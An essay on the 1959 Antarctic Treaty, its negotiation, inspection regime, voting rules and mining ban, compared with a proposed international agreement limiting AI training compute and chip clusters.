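# The Antarctic Treaty as a precedent for international agreements on AI

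## How the Antarctic Treaty was made and what it says

Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, reserving Antarctica for peaceful use and scientific research. People who write about the governance of artificial intelligence cite it, often alongside the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, as evidence that rivals can agree to limit an activity they fear before it becomes established. Diplomats had treated it as a precedent long before that. *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019) showed that the Outer Space Treaty's bans on military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests repeat the Antarctic wording almost exactly.

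### The territorial dispute

By the late 1940s seven states, known as the claimant states, asserted sovereignty over parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. A draft American policy circulated in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)* (1957) listed two large unclaimed areas, one of them a wedge from 90 to 150 degrees west. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which reaches towards South America. TIME's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that the British called this land Graham Land, the Argentines called it San Martin Land and the Chileans called it O'Higgins Land.

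Britain, Argentina, Chile and the United States all sent military expeditions to Antarctica between 1943 and 1948, according to Marie Jacobsson, a lawyer at the Swedish foreign ministry, in Berkman, Lang and colleagues' *Science Diplomacy* (2011). Britain and Argentina clashed at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula, in 1952, which Beck's *Fifty years on* counts among the decade's few newsworthy Antarctic events. Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but the court struck the case from its list because Argentina had not accepted its jurisdiction.

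The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the seven claims and made none of their own, though both kept the option open. The United States reserved rights based on American discovery and exploration. The Soviet Union had a weaker case, based on the Russian navigator Bellingshausen's voyage of 1819–21, but in June 1950 it told seven governments that it would not recognise any settlement reached without it. For most of the decade, American policy aimed at a settlement that left the Soviet Union out. The objectives in the draft that Boggs circulated still included control by "friendly powers" and the exclusion of "our most probable enemies".

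Several plans for shared rule had failed by then. In 1948 the US State Department proposed a United Nations trusteeship, in which named states would administer the territory on terms approved by the UN. The administrators would have been the seven claimants and the United States, which planned to make its own claim so that it could join on an equal footing. Britain raised objections, and Argentina and Chile reacted badly, so the department sent all seven claimants a plan for a condominium, or joint sovereignty, under a commission that would decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Norway thought this unnecessary, Argentina and Chile refused, and France wanted a version that left its sovereignty intact. Only Britain and New Zealand clearly accepted the plan as a basis for talks. Sources differ on Australia, which refused according to Boggs's papers but reluctantly went along according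 to Jacobsson.

Chile made a more modest proposal through Professor Julio Escudero. He suggested that the interested states freeze their legal positions for five or ten years, during which nothing anyone did in Antarctica would help or harm a claim. The State Department passed over this idea at first and then adopted it. Its 1950 draft declaration combined the freeze with freedom of research, exchange of scientific information and a boundary at 60 degrees south, all of which survive in the treaty. The Korean War slowed the talks. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that by then President Eisenhower was again asking for soundings about a condominium. India tried that year to put Antarctica on the UN General Assembly's agenda because it was concerned that somebody would test nuclear weapons there, but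 it withdrew the item after the claimants objected.

### The International Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year (IGY), which broke the deadlock, began as a plan for research on the upper atmosphere. In 1950, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the programme, a scientific commission on the ionosphere proposed a third Polar Year, a successor to the coordinated polar observations of 1932–33. As more countries joined, the organisers widened the plan from the poles to the whole planet and renamed it the IGY. It ran from July 1957 to December 1958, to coincide with a peak in sunspot activity. International scientific unions ran it rather than governments, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to join. The Soviet Union did not belong to the parent council but took part through several of its subsidiary bodies. Twelve states did research in Antarctica: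 the seven claimants, the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa.

Scientists could not have shared the continent while every new hut counted as evidence of ownership. At a planning conference in Paris in 1955, the French chairman, Georges Laclavère, ruled political discussion out of order, and the delegates resolved unanimously that their aims were exclusively scientific. Governments accepted this, and the resulting "gentlemen's agreement" set legal disputes aside for the duration of the programme without a treaty.

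The arrangement was fragile. TIME reported that three of the four active Soviet stations were inside the territory that Australia claimed, and American officials saw signs that the Soviet parties meant to stay. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), the diplomat Robert Murphy warned at the January 1958 meeting that Moscow might base a claim on research that was supposed to carry no political implications. American planners were also considering a claim. The draft policy of 1957 advised against announcing one during the IGY, since this might wreck the cooperation, and tentatively scheduled the announcement for 1 January 1959, the day after the programme closed.

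The scientists had produced a temporary truce, but the minutes of the National Security Council (1958) for 6 March, the meeting that settled the American position, suggest that other motives mattered more in producing the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to claim land at once and give the Soviet Union no say. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he had started out with the same view but dropped it because he saw no way to remove the Soviets from Antarctica except by force. He now thought that demilitarising the whole area would satisfy legitimate American aims. He was worried about the next twenty years or more, and he compared Antarctica with Alaska, which few people had thought useful when the United States bought it. Admiral Arleigh Burke, speaking for the Chiefs, doubted that bases in Antarctica were practical at all. The discussion covers bases, claims, propaganda and the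 difficulty of inspection, but not research.

Beck reads the wider record the same way, arguing that no government was eager to put weapons in Antarctica but each wanted to deny it to the other side. He quotes John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years and attributed the treaty largely to a "fear of chaos" over territorial claims. In Heap's account, the parties gained little by signing but could have lost a good deal if they hadn't.

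That seems right about motive, but it doesn't explain why an agreement became possible in 1958 and not in 1950, when most of the text already existed in draft. The IGY had put Soviet stations on the continent, which ended any realistic hope of a settlement without the Soviet Union. It had also given twelve governments a season's experience of working together while their claims were set aside, and a deadline for replacing that truce. I would not choose between the two causes on this evidence, but security explains why the United States wanted a treaty, and the IGY explains much of the treaty's timing, membership and form.

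### Negotiation, 1958–59

Britain opened private talks with the United States, Australia and New Zealand in 1957, assuming that any agreement would have to include the Soviet Union. On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the eleven other states with IGY programmes in Antarctica to negotiate. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica* (1958), issued the next day, proposed continuing the IGY's cooperation after it ended and setting up "joint administrative arrangements" for the continent. A working group of diplomats then met in secret in Washington. Paul Berkman, in a note printed alongside Beck, says the group met sixty times over eighteen months.

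By the spring of 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union had few disagreements left over the treaty. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) describes a lunch at which the Soviet ambassador went through the draft with Paul Daniels, the chief American negotiator, and found no basic disagreement on peaceful use or inspection. After two more meetings that week, Daniels judged that the two sides still differed only on how to settle disputes and which other states could join. The Soviet Union favoured wider membership, but the American instructions, in the U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* (1959), ruled out any clause that would admit states outside the UN and its specialised agencies. The final text lets any UN member join and admits others only by unanimous invitation. Disputes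 go to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute consents.

The formal conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959 with draft articles already prepared. According to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* (1959), France unexpectedly arrived with new instructions to seek the removal of a provision protecting states that did not recognise the claims. The Americans called the provision essential, and it stayed.

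A harder argument concerned nuclear explosions. The draft already banned weapons tests, but it did not clearly cover "peaceful" explosions for civil purposes. On 3 November the delegates spent a whole morning on an Australian-Argentine proposal to allow such explosions, and the disposal of fissionable waste, if a country first notified and consulted the other parties. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* records the replies. The Soviet Union wanted a flat ban, arguing that the exception would undermine the article on peaceful use and complicate inspection, but it would also have accepted a treaty with no article on the subject. Chile preferred a ban but would permit atomic energy if all parties approved. New Zealand ranked four options, with complete prohibition first. Argentina also preferred prohibition, although it was prepared to settle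 for its own weaker text. The conference adopted the ban, and Musto gives Argentina's delegation the most credit for it.

The twelve states signed the treaty on 1 December 1959. Beck thinks the timing was fortunate, because relations between Washington and Moscow had warmed that autumn and collapsed five months after the signing, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Still, the treaty needed ratification by all twelve signatories, and they all ratified it after the U-2 affair. Britain was first, on 31 May 1960. Argentina, Australia and Chile were last, on 23 June 1961, and the treaty entered into force that day.

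### The main articles

*The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1959) has fourteen articles. They apply to the area south of 60 degrees south latitude, including ice shelves, but do not affect any state's rights on the high seas there.

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples, so the ban also covers military measures it does not list. Military personnel and equipment may still go there for research or any other peaceful purpose, so whether a ship or aircraft is allowed depends on how it is used, whoever owns it. Daniels had told the Soviet ambassador that the American scientific programme, and those of several other countries, could not continue without this exception.

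Article II continues the freedom of scientific investigation and the cooperation "as applied during the International Geophysical Year", so what that freedom includes depends on how the IGY worked. Article III requires the parties to exchange research plans, exchange scientists between expeditions and stations, and make observations and results freely available, but only "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". This leaves each government some room to decide what it can share. In *The resilience of scientific co-operation as a foundational principle*, Leary and Jabour found no substantive disagreement in the negotiating documents over giving science a central role. But Chile's proposal for an Antarctic research institute failed, and coordination fell to a non-governmental committee that scientists had set up in 1958 to continue the IGY's work.

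Article V prohibits nuclear explosions in Antarctica, whatever their purpose, and the disposal of radioactive waste there. It does not prohibit nuclear power. If all the consultative parties (the members with a vote) later join a wider international agreement on these matters, its rules will also apply in Antarctica.

The treaty also sets the territorial claims aside without settling them (Article IV), opens all stations to inspection (Article VII), and provides for regular meetings (Article IX). It has no end date. Article XII allows any consultative party to call for a review conference after thirty years, but many people came to believe that the treaty would expire in 1991, and Daniels himself later wrote that it ran for thirty years.

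### What the treaty left out

Eisenhower's joint administration never appeared. The treaty created no governing body and no permanent staff, and it did not decide who owned anything.

People were using the region long before the treaty. Sealers had hunted around the Antarctic Peninsula since the 1820s, and whaling fleets, including a Soviet one after the Second World War, worked the surrounding ocean. Countries had also made territorial claims, set up stations and sent military expeditions before the negotiations began. The treaty was preemptive governance, meaning rules agreed before an activity has begun or become entrenched, chiefly for nuclear explosions and permanent military bases. Even there, the parties gave up little that they were planning to do. Sealing and whaling continued. Negotiators regarded fishing as a freedom of the high seas, and the treaty mentions the conservation of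 living resources only as a subject for later meetings.

None of the treaty's fourteen articles mentions minerals. Jacobsson, in Berkman and colleagues, gives two reasons. Governments judged at the time that the continent held nothing worth extracting, and many also saw that resources would need an agreement some day but found the issue too complicated to attempt. A rule on mining would have had to specify who could license a mine and collect the royalties. That would have reopened the question of sovereignty, and there was little reason to do so while no one expected to mine. The omission was not an oversight, since an American plan of 1939 had promised the governments of the Americas equal opportunities to develop any resources that surveys might find, and the draft policy that Boggs circulated in 1957 still listed access to useful natural resources among the objectives of the United States.

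## Setting claims aside and opening bases to inspection

The treaty left the seven territorial claims and all objections to them in place. Under Article IV, neither signing the treaty nor any later activity in Antarctica would affect a state's legal position on those claims. Article VII gave each voting member the right to inspect the others' activities there.

### Article IV, clause by clause

Under clause (a) of Article IV's first paragraph, a state that joins the treaty does not renounce any claim it has already made. Clause (b) gives the same protection to a "basis of claim", the grounds on which a state could make a claim, such as exploration by its nationals. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) names two states that maintain such a basis, the United States and Russia. Clause (c) preserves each party's position on whether to recognise other states' claims. Japan could therefore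 sign alongside seven claimant states without recognising any of their claims.

Under the second paragraph, nothing anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one during that time. The word "denying" matters because states have traditionally held remote territory by acting as its government, and a rival's unchallenged presence could weaken their title. Without this protection, a claimant might have felt obliged to protest every foreign hut or keep open stations it did not need.

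Australia, a claimant, had reason to accept these terms. Soviet stations already stood on land it claimed, and it had no realistic way to remove them. Article IV left the stations in place but stopped them from counting as evidence of ownership. In return, Australia's own stations no longer strengthened its claim. Belgium, Japan and South Africa, which claimed nothing, could work anywhere on the continent without having to recognise anyone's claim. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept the option of making a claim, and each knew that the other could not do so while the treaty lasted. At the conference, the Americans had refused to give up the safeguard for states that recognised no claims.

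William Muntean, a former State Department official who led an American inspection in 2020, argues in CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action* that the claimants insisted on the bans on military activity and nuclear explosions because of Article IV. He says they did not want anyone to threaten their home territory from land they claimed but could not administer. That fits Argentina's stand on nuclear explosions, although Washington also wanted demilitarisation for its own reasons.

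Article IV removes the legal effect of activity in Antarctica on territorial claims and bars new claims. Muntean writes that it "freezes" the claims, a common but loose shorthand. The claimants never agreed to suspend their claims, and activity on the ground did not stop. China opened its fifth station in February 2024, on a part of the Ross Sea coast that New Zealand claims. Muntean adds that the article prevents any country from enforcing its claim, but this overstates the text. Under Article VIII, inspectors, exchanged scientists and their staff are subject only to the jurisdiction of their own state. The treaty leaves open who has jurisdiction over everyone else.

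### An illustration: chip export controls

Two hypothetical states might use the same device in an AI agreement. State A restricts sales of advanced AI chips to State B. A considers the restrictions a legitimate security measure, and B considers them unlawful. Both are worried enough about very large training runs (the computations that produce new models) to agree to limit their size. Under a clause modelled on Article IV, A would keep whatever right it has to control exports, B would keep its legal complaint, and neither would accept the other's view. Under a second clause, nothing either state did to carry out the agreement could count as evidence in the dispute.

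B would need that second clause. To show that it was respecting the ceiling, B would have to declare its chips, and some of them might have reached it in breach of A's controls. Without the clause, declaring those chips would mean admitting the breach. A real agreement could run into this problem quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). Their draft gives each party 120 days to register its chip clusters above a small size, with serial numbers where available. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s,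 a type of Nvidia AI chip, into China.

The clause could set aside the legality of the controls, but A and B would still have to agree on future sales, since an agreement that counts chips must also regulate who gets more of them. Scher and colleagues' draft would approve chip sales between members by default, but would require the consent of both the United States and China for sales of chipmaking equipment. Terms like these would settle much of the practical dispute even if the legal question stayed open.

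The parallel fails more seriously over what each side gains while the agreement is in force. Under Article IV, building a station gives a state no title to territory, because title is a legal status and the parties can decide what counts towards it. No clause can stop a data centre built during an AI agreement from giving its owner real capability, and a model trained during the agreement still works after it ends. Runways and stations would also give a state an advantage in Antarctica if the treaty collapsed, but a state that left an AI agreement with more chips or better models could use its advantage anywhere.

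An AI agreement would therefore need physical controls, not just legal wording like Article IV's. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the governing council may limit annual chip production to prevent stockpiling. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. They acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. A government that leaves to protect its supreme interests also seems unlikely to give up equipment it wants to use. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. Even a state that complied would keep whatever its researchers had learned.

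### Inspection and advance notice under Article VII

Only consultative parties, the members with a vote, may appoint inspectors, whom the treaty calls observers. According to the official text published by the United Nations, inspectors must be nationals of the state that appoints them, and that state must give their names to the other consultative parties. No one else has to approve the inspectors or the choice of site.

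Observers have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every area of Antarctica, including stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft at the places where they load or unload cargo or people. This rule does not cover ships at sea. The consultative parties may also observe any area from the air. Because observers answer only to their own country's courts, a claimant cannot prosecute them for entering land it regards as its own.

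The treaty does not require inspection teams to be joint or neutral. Muntean explains that the United States insisted on the right to inspect alone because it had struggled to organise multinational inspections during the Korean War.

Article VII also requires every party to give the others advance notice of its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring for research or other peaceful purposes. Inspectors can then compare what they find with what the state declared.

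### The inspection record

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, at the American stations at McMurdo and the South Pole. The United States followed in 1964 with a tour that included two Soviet facilities. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the American team to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative. The US government published the findings, partly to show the Soviet government that inspection need not be hostile.

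Muntean counts 60 inspections from 1961 to February 2020, about one a year, using the treaty secretariat's figures. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* describes another in December 2023, so the total is at least 61. Britain's eight inspections covered 138 sites. Twelve countries carried out inspections in the first three decades and 22 in the next three, compared with 29 consultative parties today. The United States has carried out 17, the most of any country, but only two since 2013. China has carried out two, in 1990 and 2015, and Russia took part in two with the United States in 2012.

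Claimants mostly inspect the areas they claim. All of Argentina's and Chile's inspections were in such areas, as were six of Britain's eight. Under Article IV, these visits don't count as evidence of ownership, though outside Antarctica they might look like a government policing its own territory. In 2020 the American team went to the Ross Sea coast, which New Zealand claims, without telling New Zealand, which showed that a claimant has no say over who inspects the land it claims.

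That team visited Chinese, Italian and South Korean stations. CSIS reports that the team found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, and no breach of the rules on peaceful use. It found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, which the treaty permits. An Australian team visited six stations in the same season, including two Chinese and one Russian. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Australian Antarctic Treaty Inspections 2020* reports that this team had full access to all areas, got answers to all its questions, and found that the stations complied with the treaty's fundamental requirements.

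These results are good evidence that nobody had built fortifications at the inspected sites, but weaker evidence about anything small or easy to move. Press and McGee (2026), in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System*, note that most stations get prior notice for safety reasons. The American team in 2020 gave about 36 hours' notice. Because of distance, cost and weather, inspectors rarely reach many facilities and have never reached some. France's Dumont d'Urville station was not inspected between 1995 and 2023. No inspector entered Russia's Molodezhnaya station between 1983 and 2020, although Australians observed it from the air in 2010.

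Equipment with both civilian and military uses is harder still to judge. OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) argues that Chinese research facilities in Antarctica are important to China's rivalry with the United States in space. An inspector can photograph a satellite antenna without learning who uses its data. The treaty permits or forbids much equipment according to its use, so access to the building may not be enough to determine whether the equipment is allowed.

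Compliance with the notice requirement is poor. The parties have used a shared electronic reporting system since 2012, but Muntean writes that by 2023 only 10 of the 29 consultative parties had filed an annual report in each of the previous ten years. China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no party reports its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. Governments also disagree about which activities need notice, according to McGee and Shibata (2026) in *Beyond Article V*. In one of their examples, Russia planned in 2020 to send a nuclear-powered cargo ship with building materials for Vostok station, but mechanical trouble ended the voyage early. They found no public record of an environmental assessment, and the parties did not comment on its absence at the next year's treaty meetings.

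When inspectors find something wrong, their report goes to the consultative parties, but the treaty sets no penalty. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that a small secretariat exists but that no body oversees implementation, which leaves the parties to negotiate, arbitrate or agree to go to court. Mild pressure can be enough for a modest problem. In 2020, American inspectors urged China to submit the final environmental evaluation for its new station, and China completed it in October 2021. A government caught hiding a weapon would have much more reason to resist than one with an overdue document.

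### What inspectors could and could not see in AI

A large data centre is the closest thing in AI to an Antarctic station. It occupies a big site, gives off a lot of heat and needs heavy power lines, all of which satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find any centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about centres with the power of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find.

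Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the arithmetic steps of a computation. Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP requires approval, and training with more is banned. No one may keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The table gives their estimates of how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds, and when authorities should have found the clusters.

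| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for locating clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The clusters that could break the limit fastest are also the easiest to find, which makes verification easier. The last row is less reassuring, because it conflicts with the draft's 120-day deadline for registering every covered cluster and assumes that training methods will not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. After *n* years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take 10²⁴/3ⁿ, which falls to 10²² in a little over four years. At that point,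 16 chips could train a model as capable as one at the agreement's original limit in about a week. The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware.

Racks of chips in a data centre look much the same to an inspector whether they are training a new model or running an old one. The draft therefore proposes continuous monitoring with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check the declarations. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off. For training between the two thresholds, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing after checking its code. Checking what existing models are being used for is harder. The draft puts less weight on this because, in August 2025, Scher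 and colleagues did not think that running existing models would do much to advance superintelligence, though models have improved a great deal since then.

Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are files that someone can copy to another site. Algorithms may exist only in a notebook or in a researcher's memory. Here the draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough that tracking many of them is plausible. They concede that a handful of people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

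Inspecting AI developers risks exposing more valuable secrets than inspecting Antarctic bases did. The Antarctic parties had already promised to share their scientific results, so an inspector who saw everything learned little worth stealing. An inspector who reads a frontier developer's training code may learn how to build a competing model. The draft therefore forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices away and allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. The Soviet Union also treated sites differently, accepting inspection of its Antarctic stations while, as Press and McGee note, on-site inspection of national facilities elsewhere remained a sticking point.

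This may be why Scher and colleagues model their proposed inspections on nuclear safeguards, missile treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allowed inspectors into factories and bases on national territory. They do not mention the Antarctic Treaty.

The draft agreement is in one respect weaker than Article VII when it comes to suspected secret sites. A short-notice inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. No rule requires a member under suspicion to abstain, so as written, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. Each power would still have its own intelligence services, but a consultative party in Antarctica can send an inspection team without anyone's approval.

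The draft sets out a far tougher response to suspected violations than the Antarctic Treaty does. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft authorises any member with credible evidence of a violation to sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, subject to review by the council. The Antarctic Treaty contains nothing similar. There would be time to negotiate over an illegal Antarctic base, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

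Outside evaluators already have some access to AI companies, on terms the companies set. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, have each evaluated models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Evaluators who can test a model directly may learn far more about it than an inspector who looks at racks of chips, but they can do so only if the company invites them. Under Article VII, the United States could inspect a Soviet base whether or not the Soviet Union approved of the inspectors. China has no such right at Anthropic or OpenAI, and it has little reason to trust the findings of an American nonprofit that an American company selected.

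## Who decides, and how mining came to be banned

The Antarctic Treaty has 58 members, and 29 of them, the consultative parties, have a vote, according to *Overview and key outcomes of the 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2026). A consultative party can inspect a rival's station without permission, but any one of them can block a decision, including a new rule.

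### How a state gains a vote

The twelve original signatories keep their votes whether or not they stay active in Antarctica. Under Article IX, a state that joins later has a vote only while it shows its interest by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there", for instance by setting up a station or sending an expedition.

In the 1980s, the voting states had to defend at the United Nations the requirement that a state do research in Antarctica to gain a vote. Hayashi, a member of Japan's UN mission, recorded their reasons in *The Antarctica Question in the United Nations* (1986). New Zealand argued that a state with a research programme takes on practical, financial and legal responsibilities, and must consult the other states working there to meet them. Britain argued that decisions almost always restricted what the voting states could do, so states with no activity in Antarctica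 should not be able to block those decisions. Research also benefits other countries, since the treaty asks members to share their results.

In 1977, when Poland became the first state to apply for a vote, Britain and the United States disagreed about whether doing the research gave a newcomer the right to vote or the existing voters could choose whether to admit it. Shibata (2024) explains in *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process* that the American view prevailed and that the research creates a right, which the existing voters merely acknowledge. But they must all agree that the applicant has done enough, so in practice any of them can keep it out.

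The parties must also be unanimous to decide anything at their meetings, which have been annual since 1994. *The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty at 20* (Arpi, 2026) describes three kinds of text they can adopt. Measures become legally binding only after every consultative party has approved them again following the meeting. Decisions deal with internal business, and Resolutions give advice.

One stubborn government can cause a long delay. By 1992 all the parties agreed that they needed a secretariat, and Argentina offered to host it in Buenos Aires. Britain, whose claim overlaps Argentina's, feared that Argentina would use the office to undermine British rights. It held out until 2001, and the secretariat opened in 2004. But a claimant state has much less to fear from joining if it cannot be outvoted.

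### The challenge at the United Nations

In September 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica belonged to the international community. He suggested that the UN administer it or that the "present occupants" act as trustees for everyone else. Governments had just negotiated a law of the sea convention that declared deep-seabed minerals the "common heritage of mankind". The consultative parties were starting to negotiate rules for Antarctic mining among themselves.

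Malaysia won support from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states outside the Cold War alliances. In August 1983, Malaysia joined Antigua and Barbuda in asking for a debate. The UN General Assembly's *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* (1983) acknowledged the treaty's scientific achievements but called for a "truly universal framework" under the UN.

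Malaysia complained mainly that most countries could not afford the research needed to earn a vote. Antigua and Barbuda told the UN General Assembly in 1984 that an "exclusive club" should not manage the continent. Other states objected to closed meetings, to territorial claims they regarded as colonial, and to the vote held by South Africa, then under apartheid.

The critics wanted different things. The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* reported in 1983 that Malaysia and most other developing countries were not calling Antarctica a common heritage. Several countries did call it that in the debates that followed, and the Organization of African Unity adopted the position in 1985. According to Hayashi, the idea usually meant that no state could own the land or its resources, that all states would manage them jointly and share the benefits,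 and that the continent would stay peaceful and keep its resources for future generations.

Australia replied on behalf of the consultative parties in a letter reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Question of Antarctica* (1983). It said that any country could join the treaty, that the treaty had prevented conflict, and that trying to replace it could lead to an arms race and new territorial claims. In the debates, members added that Antarctica already had a working system, whereas the seabed and outer space had lacked settled law when states wrote rules for them.

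Britain's argument that the voting states were only restricting themselves was a good defence of rules about stations and waste. It was much weaker for minerals, because a mining agreement would determine who could profit from resources that outsiders also wanted. The members replied that they did not intend to keep the minerals for themselves, but they kept the vote on the new rules.

They also brought in the largest outsiders. India had twice tried to put Antarctica on the UN's agenda in the 1950s. It joined the treaty on 19 August 1983, eight days after Malaysia's formal request, and had a vote by 12 September, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Brazil also gained a vote that September, and China gained one in October 1985.

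India's admission soon helped the existing voting members. In 1984 Malaysia tried to get the Non-Aligned Movement to back a special UN committee on Antarctica. Hayashi attributes the failure of that effort mainly to India, which chaired the movement, and Argentina. The timing makes it look as if the members admitted India to win it over, though they still had to accept that it had done substantial research.

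The members also made smaller concessions, such as letting parties without a vote observe their meetings from 1983 onward. Malaysia kept up the pressure. In *Question of Antarctica* (1988), the UN General Assembly called for every state to take part in negotiating any minerals regime, but the consultative parties had already finished their own text. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* (Tepper and Haward, 2005) traces the country's gradual move from challenging the system to working with it. Malaysia eventually joined the treaty and is among the 28 members without a vote on Shibata's 2024 list.

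### From restraint to prohibition

The parties first dealt with mining by urging their own nationals and other states, in 1977, not to explore for or extract minerals while the parties worked on common rules. There was some commercial interest at the time. In 1979 a Gulf Oil representative suggested that the most promising parts of the Ross and Weddell Seas might hold 50 billion barrels of oil.

Formal negotiations on mining began in 1982 and produced the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, or CRAMRA, in June 1988. It would have allowed mining under strict conditions. A commission would first have had to agree by consensus to open an area. A smaller committee, with seats for any state claiming that area and for both superpowers, would then have considered applications. Mining could not have gone ahead without enough information to judge its environmental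 effects.

CRAMRA could not enter into force without the claimant states, so any one of them could block it by refusing to join. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France soon opposed the convention too. *The Antarctic Treaty System*, a handbook of the treaty's documents, records that no state had ratified it.

Environmental groups had campaigned for years to make Antarctica a "world park", and the French explorer Jacques Cousteau led a popular petition against CRAMRA. Two accidents helped their case. An Argentine supply ship ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula in January 1989 and leaked diesel, and the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March.

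Domestic politics also mattered, especially in Australia, where the Labor government wanted environmentalists' votes. Its treasurer, Paul Keating, objected that the convention did not guarantee Australia royalties from mining on land it claimed. The third explanation is that little money was at stake. Nobody had found a deposit worth the cost of extracting it, and oil prices had collapsed in 1986.

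Poor prospects for profit can't explain the reversal by themselves, because they were just as poor in June 1988, when the same governments adopted CRAMRA. The campaigns, the accidents and Australian politics better explain the change of mind in 1989, although it is hard to separate the campaigns from the politics they influenced. The lack of profit probably explains why states that had spent six years negotiating CRAMRA gave it up within about two years, since few companies had a reason to fight for it.

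The parties signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection, or Madrid Protocol, in October 1991. Article 7, a single sentence, prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources, "other than scientific research". The protocol also requires environmental assessments and set up a committee to advise on them. The protocol entered into force in January 1998.

### Why the ban does not expire in 2048

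The mining ban has no end date, though many people believe it ends in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains that the confusion comes from a review clause. From January 2048, when the protocol will have been in force for fifty years, a conference to review it will be held only if a consultative party asks for one.

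The parties reaffirmed the ban in a 2016 resolution, and their 2023 Helsinki Declaration warned against the myth that it expires in 2048. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* objects that such statements can give the impression that nothing could ever end the ban, when Article 25 of the protocol provides ways to change it (text reproduced by the Biodiversity Center of Japan). The treaty had 26 consultative parties when they adopted the protocol in 1991, and it has 29 now.

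| Step | What Article 25 requires | With today's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the protocol at any time | Agreement of every consultative party | All 29 |
| Adopting a change at a review conference, from 2048 | A majority of the protocol's parties, including three quarters of the 1991 consultative parties | At least 20 of the 26 |
| Bringing that change into force | Ratification by three quarters of current consultative parties, including all those of 1991 | At least 22 of the 29, including all 26, so 26 in practice |
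| Leaving the protocol | An adopted change to the mining ban that has not entered into force after three years | Any party, on two years' notice |

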